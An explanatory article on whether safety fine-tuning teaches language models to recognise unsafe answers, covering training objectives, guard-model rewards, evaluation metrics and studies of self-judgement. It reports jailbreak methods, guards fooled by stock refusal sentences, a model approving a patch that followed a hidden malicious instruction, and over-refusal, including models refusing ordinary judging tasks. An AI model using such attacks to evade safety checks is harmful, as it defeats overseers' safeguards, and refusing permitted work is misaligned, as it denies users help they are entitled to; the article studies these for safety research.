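# Does safety fine-tuning teach language models to recognise unsafe answers?

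## What safety fine-tuning trains

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to give answers that comply with safety rules. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers fine-tune the model by having it imitate safe answers, by reinforcement learning, or by both in sequence. The safety specification is the set of written rules that define which answers count as unsafe.

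*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example from its training data. A user wants help finding out where witnesses live or work, in order to harass or threaten them, and the model refuses. A tester could then open a new conversation with the same model, paste in the same request with an answer that explains how to trace a witness's home address, and ask whether that answer is safe. The correct verdict is "unsafe". Experiments that test models before and after safety training disagree about whether learning to refuse also makes a model better at reaching such verdicts, though the two tasks seem to draw on the same knowledge. The training objectives themselves give some reason to doubt that it does.

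### Imitation of safe answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests along with answers they approve of, and adjust the model so that those answers become more probable. Write $x$ for the request, $z$ for the chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer) and $y$ for the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, give the quantity that training minimises as

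$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y)\sim D_{\text{safe}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ given the request $x$, and the average is over a set $D_{\text{safe}}$ of approved examples. For a model without a chain of thought, $z$ is omitted. Unsafe answers do not appear in the formula. They become rarer only because training raises the probability of approved answers and probabilities must sum to one.

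Small amounts of data can greatly change a model's answers. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals, to questions that hired workers had written to provoke harmful output. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred made the fine-tuned models substantially safer.

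The usual method for training reasoning models goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI's researchers put the relevant part of the specification into a model's instructions and collected reasoning and answers that refer to it. They filtered these with a separate scoring model, deleted the specification from the instructions, and trained on what remained, so the model has to recall the rules. OpenAI's data are private, so researchers often use two public recipes instead.

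*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, and had a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model write five responses to each. It kept only the requests for which Llama-Guard, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, labelled all five responses safe. One of the five was then picked at random, which left 40,000 pairs of a request and a response. The reasoning in these pairs does not cite a specification. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them raised the share of safe answers it gave to plainly harmful requests from 36.4 to 53.4 percent and left its score on a coding test unchanged. Training it instead on GPT-3.5's answers to the same 40,000 requests raised the share of safe answers to 95.2 percent, but lowered the coding score from 39.3 to 14.5 percent.

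STAR-1 is smaller and does cite rules. Wang and colleagues gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, each with its own written policy. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then received each request with the matching policy and wrote reasoning that quotes the relevant rules, followed by an answer. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, the relevance of the rules quoted and the soundness of the reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 to balance the categories and sources. Training on the final set for five passes raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40 percentage points across five models.

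The written reasoning accounts for part of that gain, at least in reasoning models. When Wang and colleagues trained three of these models on the answers alone, the share of safe answers was 18.5 points lower on average than with the reasoning included. Ordinary chat models instead gained more from the answers alone (14.3 points) than from the full version (10.7 points).

### Reinforcement from a guard model

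In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the answers in advance. The model samples its own, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the highly rated ones more probable. The quantity that training maximises is the expected score $r$:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;(z,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

In safety training, the scorer is often a guard model, a separate model that only labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner* (2025) divides this task into three yes-or-no decisions: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A current example is Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the version that reads whole texts as returning a label, a category of harm and, for answers, whether the model refused. The label can be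 safe, unsafe or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe, so the same answer can score differently in each.

Guard models also make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-Guard's labels matched human labels on 88.2 percent of 272 responses from reasoning models. This was the highest rate among the four automatic methods they tried; a search for stock refusal phrases matched on 70.2 percent.

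Zhang, Chen and colleagues score answers with Qwen3Guard. An answer to a harmful request gets 1 if the guard labels it safe and 0 otherwise. An answer to a harmless request gets 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal, because a model could otherwise get full marks by refusing everything.

The scores then have to become updates. The method in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each request the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the rest of its group:

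$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. In simplified form, GRPO maximises the average of $\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i, y_i \mid x)$ over the group, which makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The full version also limits how much a single update can change the model.

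If the model writes eight answers to a harmful request and the guard labels three of them safe, the scores are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 3/8, or 0.375, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each safe answer then has an advantage of $0.625/0.484 \approx 1.29$, and each unsafe answer has $-0.375/0.484 \approx -0.77$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. The update makes the three safe answers more likely and the five unsafe answers less likely.

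If only one of the eight were safe, its advantage would be about 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to requests on which nearly all the answers get the same score. Some variants omit the division for that reason, though the model then learns less from a rare success. If all eight answers are safe, or none is, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

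The guard in this set-up reads only the answer, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in both the chain of thought and the answer. Reasoning that precedes a safe answer therefore becomes more likely, even if the reasoning is poor.

Many developers run the two stages in sequence. OpenAI followed its supervised stage with reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that had access to the specification. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also uses supervised training, on a stronger model's reasoning, followed by GRPO.

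### How researchers score the answers

The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. If $v_i$ is 1 when the answer to request $i$ is safe and 0 when it is not, then over $M$ requests

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1 - v_i)$$

Lower values are safer. The labels $v_i$ generally come from a guard model again, which can make the evaluation circular. In SafeChain, for example, Llama-Guard both filtered the training data and graded the trained models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this in their reinforcement learning runs by using one guard model for rewards and another for test labels.

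The ASR depends heavily on how the requests are worded. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a harmful answer from a safety-trained model, for instance by putting the harmful part in a role-play or a code. In an example from OpenAI, the user scrambles the letters of a question about hiding payments from the police and tells the model to reply without printing the decoded text. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the question, recognised the trick and refused. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of 4 percent for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on 50 plainly worded harmful questions. The ASR was 92 percent when an attacking program rewrote the same questions over several rounds, using the model's replies as feedback.

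A model can easily get a low ASR by over-refusing, which means turning down harmless requests, typically ones that resemble harmful ones on the surface. Bianchi and colleagues saw this in models with too many safety examples in their training data, and give the question of how to kill weeds as an example. The standard test for over-refusal is XSTest, a set of borderline but harmless requests. Wang and colleagues reduced over-refusal in STAR-1 by adding 915 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. This raised their measure of appropriate compliance from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, but lowered the share of safe answers from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.

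Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the three recipes on the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Safety training | ASR, plain harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | ASR, jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 56.0% | 90.8% |
| SafeChain | 48.9% | 44.0% | 98.0% |
| STAR-1 | 2.9% | 30.0% | 77.2% |
| GRPO | 0.0% | 12.4% | 93.6% |

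SafeChain does worse here than in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, perhaps because Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained only on its undisguised requests, which make up about half the set. STAR-1 and GRPO both nearly eliminate unsafe answers to plain requests, and GRPO does so without STAR-1's over-refusal. Neither is a general defence, because on a set of jailbreaks that manipulate the model's chain of thought, the attack success rate fell only from 100 percent to 98 percent after STAR-1 and 96 percent after GRPO.

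### What the objectives leave out

The tester in the opening example supplies a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and wants a verdict $v$. Training the ability to give that verdict directly would require an objective with a term such as $\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y)$. Neither safety fine-tuning objective has such a term; both adjust the probability of reasoning and answers given requests. In reinforcement learning, the guard model judges the answers, and its verdict reaches the model being trained only as a number that scales an update. If safety fine-tuning improves verification, it must do so by transfer from the task it does train.

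It is plausible that safety fine-tuning helps a model recognise unsafe answers to some extent. OpenAI holds that its supervised stage teaches a model the content of the specification and how to reason about it, and a model that can recall a rule against harassment might apply it to an answer it did not write. Wang and colleagues also told DeepSeek-R1 to analyse the "proposed answer" before producing it, so STAR-1's reasoning may include some judging of answers. But these are answers the model is about to give, and the filter keeps only examples that end safely. In the witness example, the reasoning is mostly about the request: the user's intent is clear and the policy covers it, so the model should refuse. The recipe does not produce examples in which a complete harmful answer is followed by the word "unsafe".

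Reinforcement learning comes closer to teaching a model to recognise unsafe answers, because it trains on the model's own unsafe answers. In the group of eight above, the update contrasts three safe answers with five unsafe ones to the same request, so it carries information about answers as well as requests. This information runs out as training succeeds, because a group of eight safe answers has no unsafe ones to compare them with.

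A model can also score well without learning anything about answers, by recognising harmful requests and refusing them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues came close to testing this in isolation. They trained models on 1,000 harmful requests, all paired with an empty chain of thought and the same one-sentence refusal, plus 100 harmless requests with ordinary answers. Such data can teach a model which requests to refuse, but they contain no unsafe answers and only one safe answer to a harmful request. Qwen3-14B's ASR, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak, fell from 60.0 to 1.3 percent, while its over-refusal rate rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 percent. The method is not one to recommend, because the same data left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average ASR at 63.3 percent and cut Qwen3-14B's coding score from 63.9 to 25.9 percent. But the Qwen3-14B result shows that a model's ASR can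 fall almost to zero even when the training data contain almost nothing about what makes an answer unsafe.

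## Producing a safe answer and recognising an unsafe one

Zhang and colleagues define verification as a function of the safety specification $S$, the request $x$ and the answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{V}(S,x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is a safe answer to } x \text{ under } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Safe generation means producing answers for which this function returns 1. The share of such answers over a set of harmful requests is one minus the ASR. Safety verification means working out the function's value for a given answer. If $\hat{v}$ is a model's verdict, the simplest score is the share of request-answer pairs for which $\hat{v}=\mathcal{V}(S,x,y)$.

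To generate safely, a model needs to produce only one safe answer per request, and a one-line refusal is usually enough. A verifier must classify any answer it receives, including answers it would never write itself. The definitions alone therefore do not guarantee that a model that answers safely can also classify other answers correctly.

Nobody can observe $\mathcal{V}$ directly, so researchers substitute labels from people or guard models. They usually put the specification in the prompt. One template from Zhang and colleagues tells the model to act as a safety reviewer, lists eleven areas of concern, such as privacy and self-harm, and then gives the request and the response. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a fixed sentence declaring the response safe or unsafe. Because the prompt contains the rules, this test measures whether the model can apply them, not whether it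 has retained them from training.

A model's internal activations may separate safe from unsafe answers even when its written verdict is wrong. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) measured how far apart four chat models' internal representations of harmful and harmless answers lay, relative to the spread within each group. The model with the clearest separation made errors on 15.5 percent of judging tasks, and the one with the least clear separation on 41.7 percent. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the correlation does not show that a model uses the separation when it writes a verdict.

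### Judging the request and judging the answer

Request classification depends on $x$ alone. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, the request is harmful however a model responds. One model may decline and offer help with the user's own network, while another lists the steps. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* and measure how often judgements of the request and the response differ. They sent about 6,000 requests to seven open-weight models and had another model label the 41,944 usable responses. Roughly half of the requests were labelled malicious, but only 3.66 percent of the responses were labelled harmful. Request and response labels agreed on 50.46 percent of pairs.

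Part of that gap comes from the data. Some of the source collections use "malicious" to mean an attempt to override a system's instructions, rather than a request for something harmful. The models also often failed on different requests. Of the 509 requests that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so no label on the request alone could predict which model would fail.

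Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on the request-response pairs, then withheld the responses at test time. For four of the classifiers, 46 to 49 percent of the pairs they flagged were harmful, compared with 58 to 64 percent when the responses were included. The request therefore provides a good deal of information about whether the answer will be unsafe, and a model could get many verdicts right without reading the answer closely.

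Three kinds of case show whether a test really concerns the answer.

A model might respond to a harmful request by explaining the dangers and pointing to sources of help, with nothing that would help the user cause harm. This answer is safe under the definition above, but many evaluations would mark it as a failure because they accept only refusals, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out. That study scores responses with one classifier for refusal and another for harmful content. A verifier that agrees with the refusal classifier may only have learned to detect refusals.

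A model can give a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, as when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child and the model names a dangerous dose. A request classifier correctly labels the question harmless, so it doesn't catch the dangerous answer. Mishra and colleagues' response label would also miss it, since it records only whether a response complies with a malicious intent. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, reproduced in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the judge poses as a malicious actor and rates how useful the response is to the plan, which makes little sense for the parent's question. A rubric in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) fits this case better because it rates the harm a response could do if a user read, believed or acted on it. The function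 $\mathcal{V}$ returns 0 here as long as the specification has a rule against dangerous advice.

**A refusal followed by harmful detail.** *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) includes a worked example for judges in which an answer condemns robbery and then gives advice that would help a robber. The correct label is "harmful" because the specification applies to the whole answer. StrongREJECT likewise does not count a disclaimer as a refusal if useful information remains. Mou and colleagues sorted the unsafe answers that five chat models gave to jailbreaks and found that between 32 and 53 percent contained an ethical or legal reminder.

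### Why safety training might improve verification

Zhang and colleagues describe the intuition that safe generation should include verification, because a model has to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour in order to answer safely. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Answering safely requires telling safe answers from unsafe ones.
2. Training on answers strengthens whatever abilities answering requires.
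3. The strengthened ability is available when someone asks the model to judge an answer.

If all three hold, a model should verify better after safety training than before it. Each of them has exceptions.

A model can answer safely without being able to recognise unsafe answers, for example by refusing every request. To be more selective, it only needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which Qwen3-14B seems to have learned to do after training on one stock refusal.

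Models sometimes give safe answers by accident, and a single safe-or-unsafe score cannot distinguish these from answers given because the model recognised the hazard. *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, has a separate label for responses that are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that process images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately. It counts a refusal as genuine only if the response shows awareness of the specific hazard, and calls the rest "blind". This probably overcounts blind refusals, since a model may recognise a hazard and refuse without mentioning it.

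*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that safety-trained models rely on cues in the request. It tested two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harmful objectives placed in long texts. Both versions always responded safely when the text stated the objective outright. When they had to piece it together from fragments, the version trained on STAR-1 gave unsafe responses 45 percent of the time, and the version trained with another method, SafePath, did so 18 percent of the time. A model that checked its draft answer against the rules would have had a further chance to notice the harm, however well the request concealed it.

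Zhang and colleagues gave jailbreaks to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and had GPT-4o judge whether the model's chain of thought examined the safety of its own possible behaviour. Safety training on STAR-1 raised the share of responses with such a check from 16.0 to 28.4 percent, and the share of safe responses from 30.4 to 59.6 percent. After training, 95.8 percent of the checked responses were safe. So out of every 100 responses, about 27 were safe after a visible check and about 32, more than half of the safe ones, were safe without one.

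The premise is more plausible for a model that tries to help as far as the rules allow. Unlike a model that gives a stock refusal, it has to judge whether its own answer stays within the rules, so that it can give general information on a dangerous subject and stop before the information becomes usable.

Safety training may only change what a model does with its existing ability to recognise harm. Models often recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Training could make them act on that recognition without improving it, in which case their judgements about what is harmful would stay the same.

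Training can also strengthen a shortcut that substitutes for recognising unsafe answers, even in guard models, which are trained to give verdicts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two large training sets for guards. One, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard can fit these data by treating refusal language as proof of safety. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding stock refusal sentences to harmful answers without changing the harmful content. On average across seven guards, at least one of three such sentences changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful" for 16.4 percent of the harmful answers. Two guards whose training data contained more varied safe responses were much less affected.

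The same could happen to a model trained only on safe answers. If most of those answers begin with an apology, the model may learn to associate apologies with safety. It would then misjudge answers that open with an apologetic refusal but then comply.

Mou and colleagues tested 13 chat models on the same 1,442 harmful requests in several formats. When the models answered the requests, at most 2.7 percent of the answers were unsafe. When they had to label a supplied answer as safe or unsafe, their error rates ranged from 7.7 to 50.1 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model can get a perfect score on the first task by refusing every request. On the second task, half of the supplied answers were harmful, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent.

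Changing the prompt within the judging task is more informative. Adding three worked examples cut the error rate of Llama 3 8B from 43.0 to 15.6 percent, and ten of the 13 models improved. The models did not change, so the instruction alone must have left some of their ability unused, although the examples may also have clarified where the line between safe and unsafe lay. Asking the models to reason before giving a verdict made 12 of the 13 worse. These were chat models from 2024 and earlier, without the training that reasoning models receive, so that result may not apply to current systems.

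Some models also refuse to judge. On a related task, picking the better of a harmful and a harmless answer, Llama 2 13B failed in 31.6 percent of cases. This includes the 13.9 percent of cases in which it gave an incoherent response, such as refusing the task. The problem persisted in a pilot experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, where up to 70 percent of judgements on unsafe requests failed or were blocked, even though the prompts explicitly gave the models the role of judge. Safety training could therefore lower a model's verification score without affecting its ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful text may also refuse to discuss it.

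### Consistency between generating and judging

The gap between producing an answer and judging one also appears outside safety. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking each to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. A model might give an example of a concept and later say whether the example is valid, or write a deliberately flawed explanation and later say whether the explanation is sound. The tests covered 491 concepts from five benchmarks, in 3,951 trials. They need no outside labels, because the model's own first output determines the verdict it should give.

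Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale the raw agreement rate $C$ by the rate $p$ that guessing would produce:

$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With two possible verdicts, a model that agrees with itself 80 percent of the time scores $(0.8-0.5)/0.5=0.6$. The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples of a concept, but 0.60 when they had to list several true examples and then confirm them. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something with all the attributes on a list, then denied that the line had them all.

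These results are evidence against the assumption that a model applies a concept in the same way when it produces answers as when it judges them. High agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that approved everything would score well on any test where the right verdict is "yes". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency. A model that writes an unsafe answer and then calls it safe is also consistent, but its verdict is wrong.

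In their medical data, for example, they compared each model's consistency on medical concepts with how often it reproduced mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for medical knowledge, a rise from chance-level to perfect consistency was associated with about three times the odds of a mistake. This association appeared only between models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it ($p=0.66$). With ten models, the association could reflect some other difference between them.

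### Judging one's own answers

A model may judge its own answers or those written by another model or a person. This distinction is less clear in experiments that compare a model before and after safety training. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from a model before safety training, then have both that version and the safety-trained versions judge them. The safety-trained versions would no longer write many of these answers, although the answers came from an earlier version of the same model.

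The most careful evidence on whether authorship affects how a model judges an answer comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from these models and had each model judge all of them, which gave 122,364 judgements. The models made each judgement in a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written the answer. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was an error.

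Some models accept more answers than others, and some make more convincing mistakes, so Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a separate term for each tendency and another for cases where a model judged its own answer. All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with adjusted odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a judge accepted 60 percent of other models' errors, it would accept about 78 percent of its own at the lowest ratio and about 93 percent at the highest.

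A model that generally prefers its own answers, right or wrong, could produce the same pattern. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, models favoured their own answers in both groups. The preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for incorrect answers (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but this difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B to minus 7 for Phi-4-Multimodal.

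Jin and colleagues leave the cause open, but one of their experiments suggests that the model has the same blind spot when it answers and when it judges. When they hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases. A model that judges an answer by solving the problem again will therefore usually approve its own mistake.

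*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation. A model's own errors are on questions it could not answer, and it is likely to misjudge answers to those questions whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies of self-preference, replacing the judge's wrong answers with equally wrong answers from other models. They attribute an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The regression in the medical study includes a term for each combination of question and judge, which should control for some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

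The finding applies only partly to safety. A medical model that misreads a scan lacks the information it would need to correct itself, but a jailbroken model may still be able to recognise that its answer is harmful, in which case solving the problem again would not reproduce the error. The finding is more likely to apply when an unsafe answer results from a lack of knowledge, as with the dangerous dose for a child.

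Studies closer to safety give mixed results. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same action as less risky when it appears in the conversation as their own. In one coding test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, whereas in a fresh conversation models usually gave risky actions a high risk score. Pasting an answer into a new conversation therefore avoids this bias, but not the one in the medical study, which already used fresh conversations.

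Two benchmarks report no clear favouritism. In *CAREBench* (2026), which concerns child safety, judges showed no strong tendency to assign lower failure rates to models from their own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on simulated mental-health counselling, and found no sign that GPT-4o-mini judged OpenAI's models more leniently. Neither result is strong evidence that favouritism is absent. The two judges in *MHSafeEval* agreed at close to chance level for five of the eight counsellor models, so a moderate bias could go undetected. Both benchmarks also looked at model families, whereas the medical study compared how each model treated its own errors and those of others.

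## How verification ability is measured

Researchers compare a model's verdicts with reference labels. There are several metrics for summarising the results, and one can rise while another falls for the same model.

### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a test set contains 100 answers, 20 of them unsafe. A judge, meaning any model that gives verdicts, flags 25 answers as unsafe and is right about 15 of them. A confusion matrix sorts the verdicts:

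| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 15 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| Safe answers | 10 false positives (FP) | 70 true negatives (TN) | 80 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.85 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.75 |
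| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.125 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 0.81 |
| Weighted F1 | average of the F1 for each class, weighted by class size | 0.86 |

Accuracy overstates a judge's ability when unsafe answers are rare. A program that labelled everything "safe" would be right about 80 of these 100 answers. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, leaves out the true negatives, which here are safe answers labelled "safe". Weighted F1 includes them by calculating F1 a second time with "safe" as the positive class, then weighting each score by that class's share of the answers. The second score is 140/155, or 0.90, and the weighted average is $0.2 \times 0.67 + 0.8 \times 0.90 \approx 0.86$. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe answers and the share of safe answers that the judge labels correctly,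 so it does not depend on how many of each the test contains.

All these measures describe verdicts at one threshold. Many models also provide a graded score, such as the gap between the scores they assign to "unsafe" and "safe" as the next word. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses this graded score and needs no fixed threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. If a researcher has only yes-or-no verdicts, the curve has a single corner, and its area equals the balanced accuracy and depends on the threshold behind those verdicts.

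Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report an extreme case of divergence between the two kinds of measure. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, which was true for half of them. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Yet the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" by a single amount, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly because they shifted the scores towards the threshold while largely preserving their order. A similar shift could explain part of the gains that Mou and colleagues got from worked examples in safety judging.

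AUROC is often hard to obtain for the newest models. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of language-model judges, points out that many commercial services no longer provide word probabilities, and that reasoning models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. By the time such a model writes "safe" or "unsafe", that reasoning has usually determined which word it will choose. Most studies therefore report F1 or accuracy.

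### What guessing scores

F1 depends on the base rate $p$, the share of test answers that are unsafe. Take a judge with recall $R$ and false positive rate $f$. As shares of the whole test set, its true positives are $pR$, its false negatives $p(1-R)$ and its false positives $(1-p)f$. Substituting these into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1=\frac{2pR}{p(1+R)+(1-p)f}$$

A judge that ignores the answer and says "unsafe" with probability $q$ has $R=f=q$, and the formula reduces to $2pq/(p+q)$. Flipping a coin ($q=0.5$) scores $p/(p+0.5)$, and always saying "unsafe" ($q=1$) scores $2p/(1+p)$. The last column of the table shows scores for the judge from the confusion matrix above, with its recall of 0.75 and false positive rate of 0.125 held fixed.

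| Base rate $p$ | F1, coin flip | F1, always "unsafe" | F1, judge from the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

An F1 of 0.7 is respectable when the base rate of unsafe answers is low but poor when it is high. When 80 percent of the answers are unsafe, a judge with real ability can have a lower F1 than a program that labels answers without reading them. Guessing this way gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 at every base rate.

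Weighted F1 penalises giving every answer the same verdict more heavily than guessing at random. On a balanced set, always saying "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.67 for the unsafe class and 0 for the safe class, which average to 0.33. Always saying "safe" also gives 0.33, whereas a coin flip gives 0.5. A weighted F1 near 0.33 on a balanced set may therefore mean that the model is giving nearly every answer the same verdict. It does not mean that the model is labelling safe answers unsafe and unsafe answers safe.

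Zhang and colleagues score verification by F1 on the unsafe class and compare it with random guessing. Their test answers come from the model before safety training, so the share of unsafe answers equals that model's attack success rate (ASR). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an ASR of 56 percent on WildJailbreak, so random guessing would score about 0.53. Labelling every answer unsafe would score about 0.72 and is therefore a more demanding baseline, though it requires no ability to verify. All versions of a model judge the same answers, so the share of unsafe answers stays fixed when researchers compare F1 before and after training. That share differs between models, which makes their F1 scores harder to compare.

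### Sensitivity and response bias

Two things determine a judge's recall and false positive rate: how well it separates unsafe from safe answers, and how readily it says "unsafe". Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, which they developed for people trying to detect faint signals. The theory assumes that each answer produces some amount of evidence of harm, that this evidence follows a bell curve for safe answers and another, shifted upwards, for unsafe ones, and that the judge says "unsafe" whenever the evidence passes a criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas:

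$$d'=z(H)-z(FA) \qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(FA)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the recall, $FA$ is the false positive rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.977)\approx 2$. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ measures response bias. It is zero for a neutral judge, and lower values mean the judge says "unsafe" more readily.

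Consider two judges with the same sensitivity. Judge A rarely flags anything, and Judge B flags an answer at the least suspicion.

| | Recall | False positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ | F1 at $p=0.5$ | F1 at $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Judge B | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2 | −1 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Judges A and B are equally good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, but B has the higher F1 on the balanced set and A has the higher F1 when one answer in five is unsafe. If safety training turned A into B, F1 would rise by 13 points on the balanced set, and a researcher might conclude that the model had learned to recognise unsafe answers. On the other set, F1 would fall by 14 points. Balanced accuracy is 0.74 for both judges, but response bias affects it too, since a neutral judge with the same sensitivity would score 0.84. AUROC would be 0.92 for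 all three judges.

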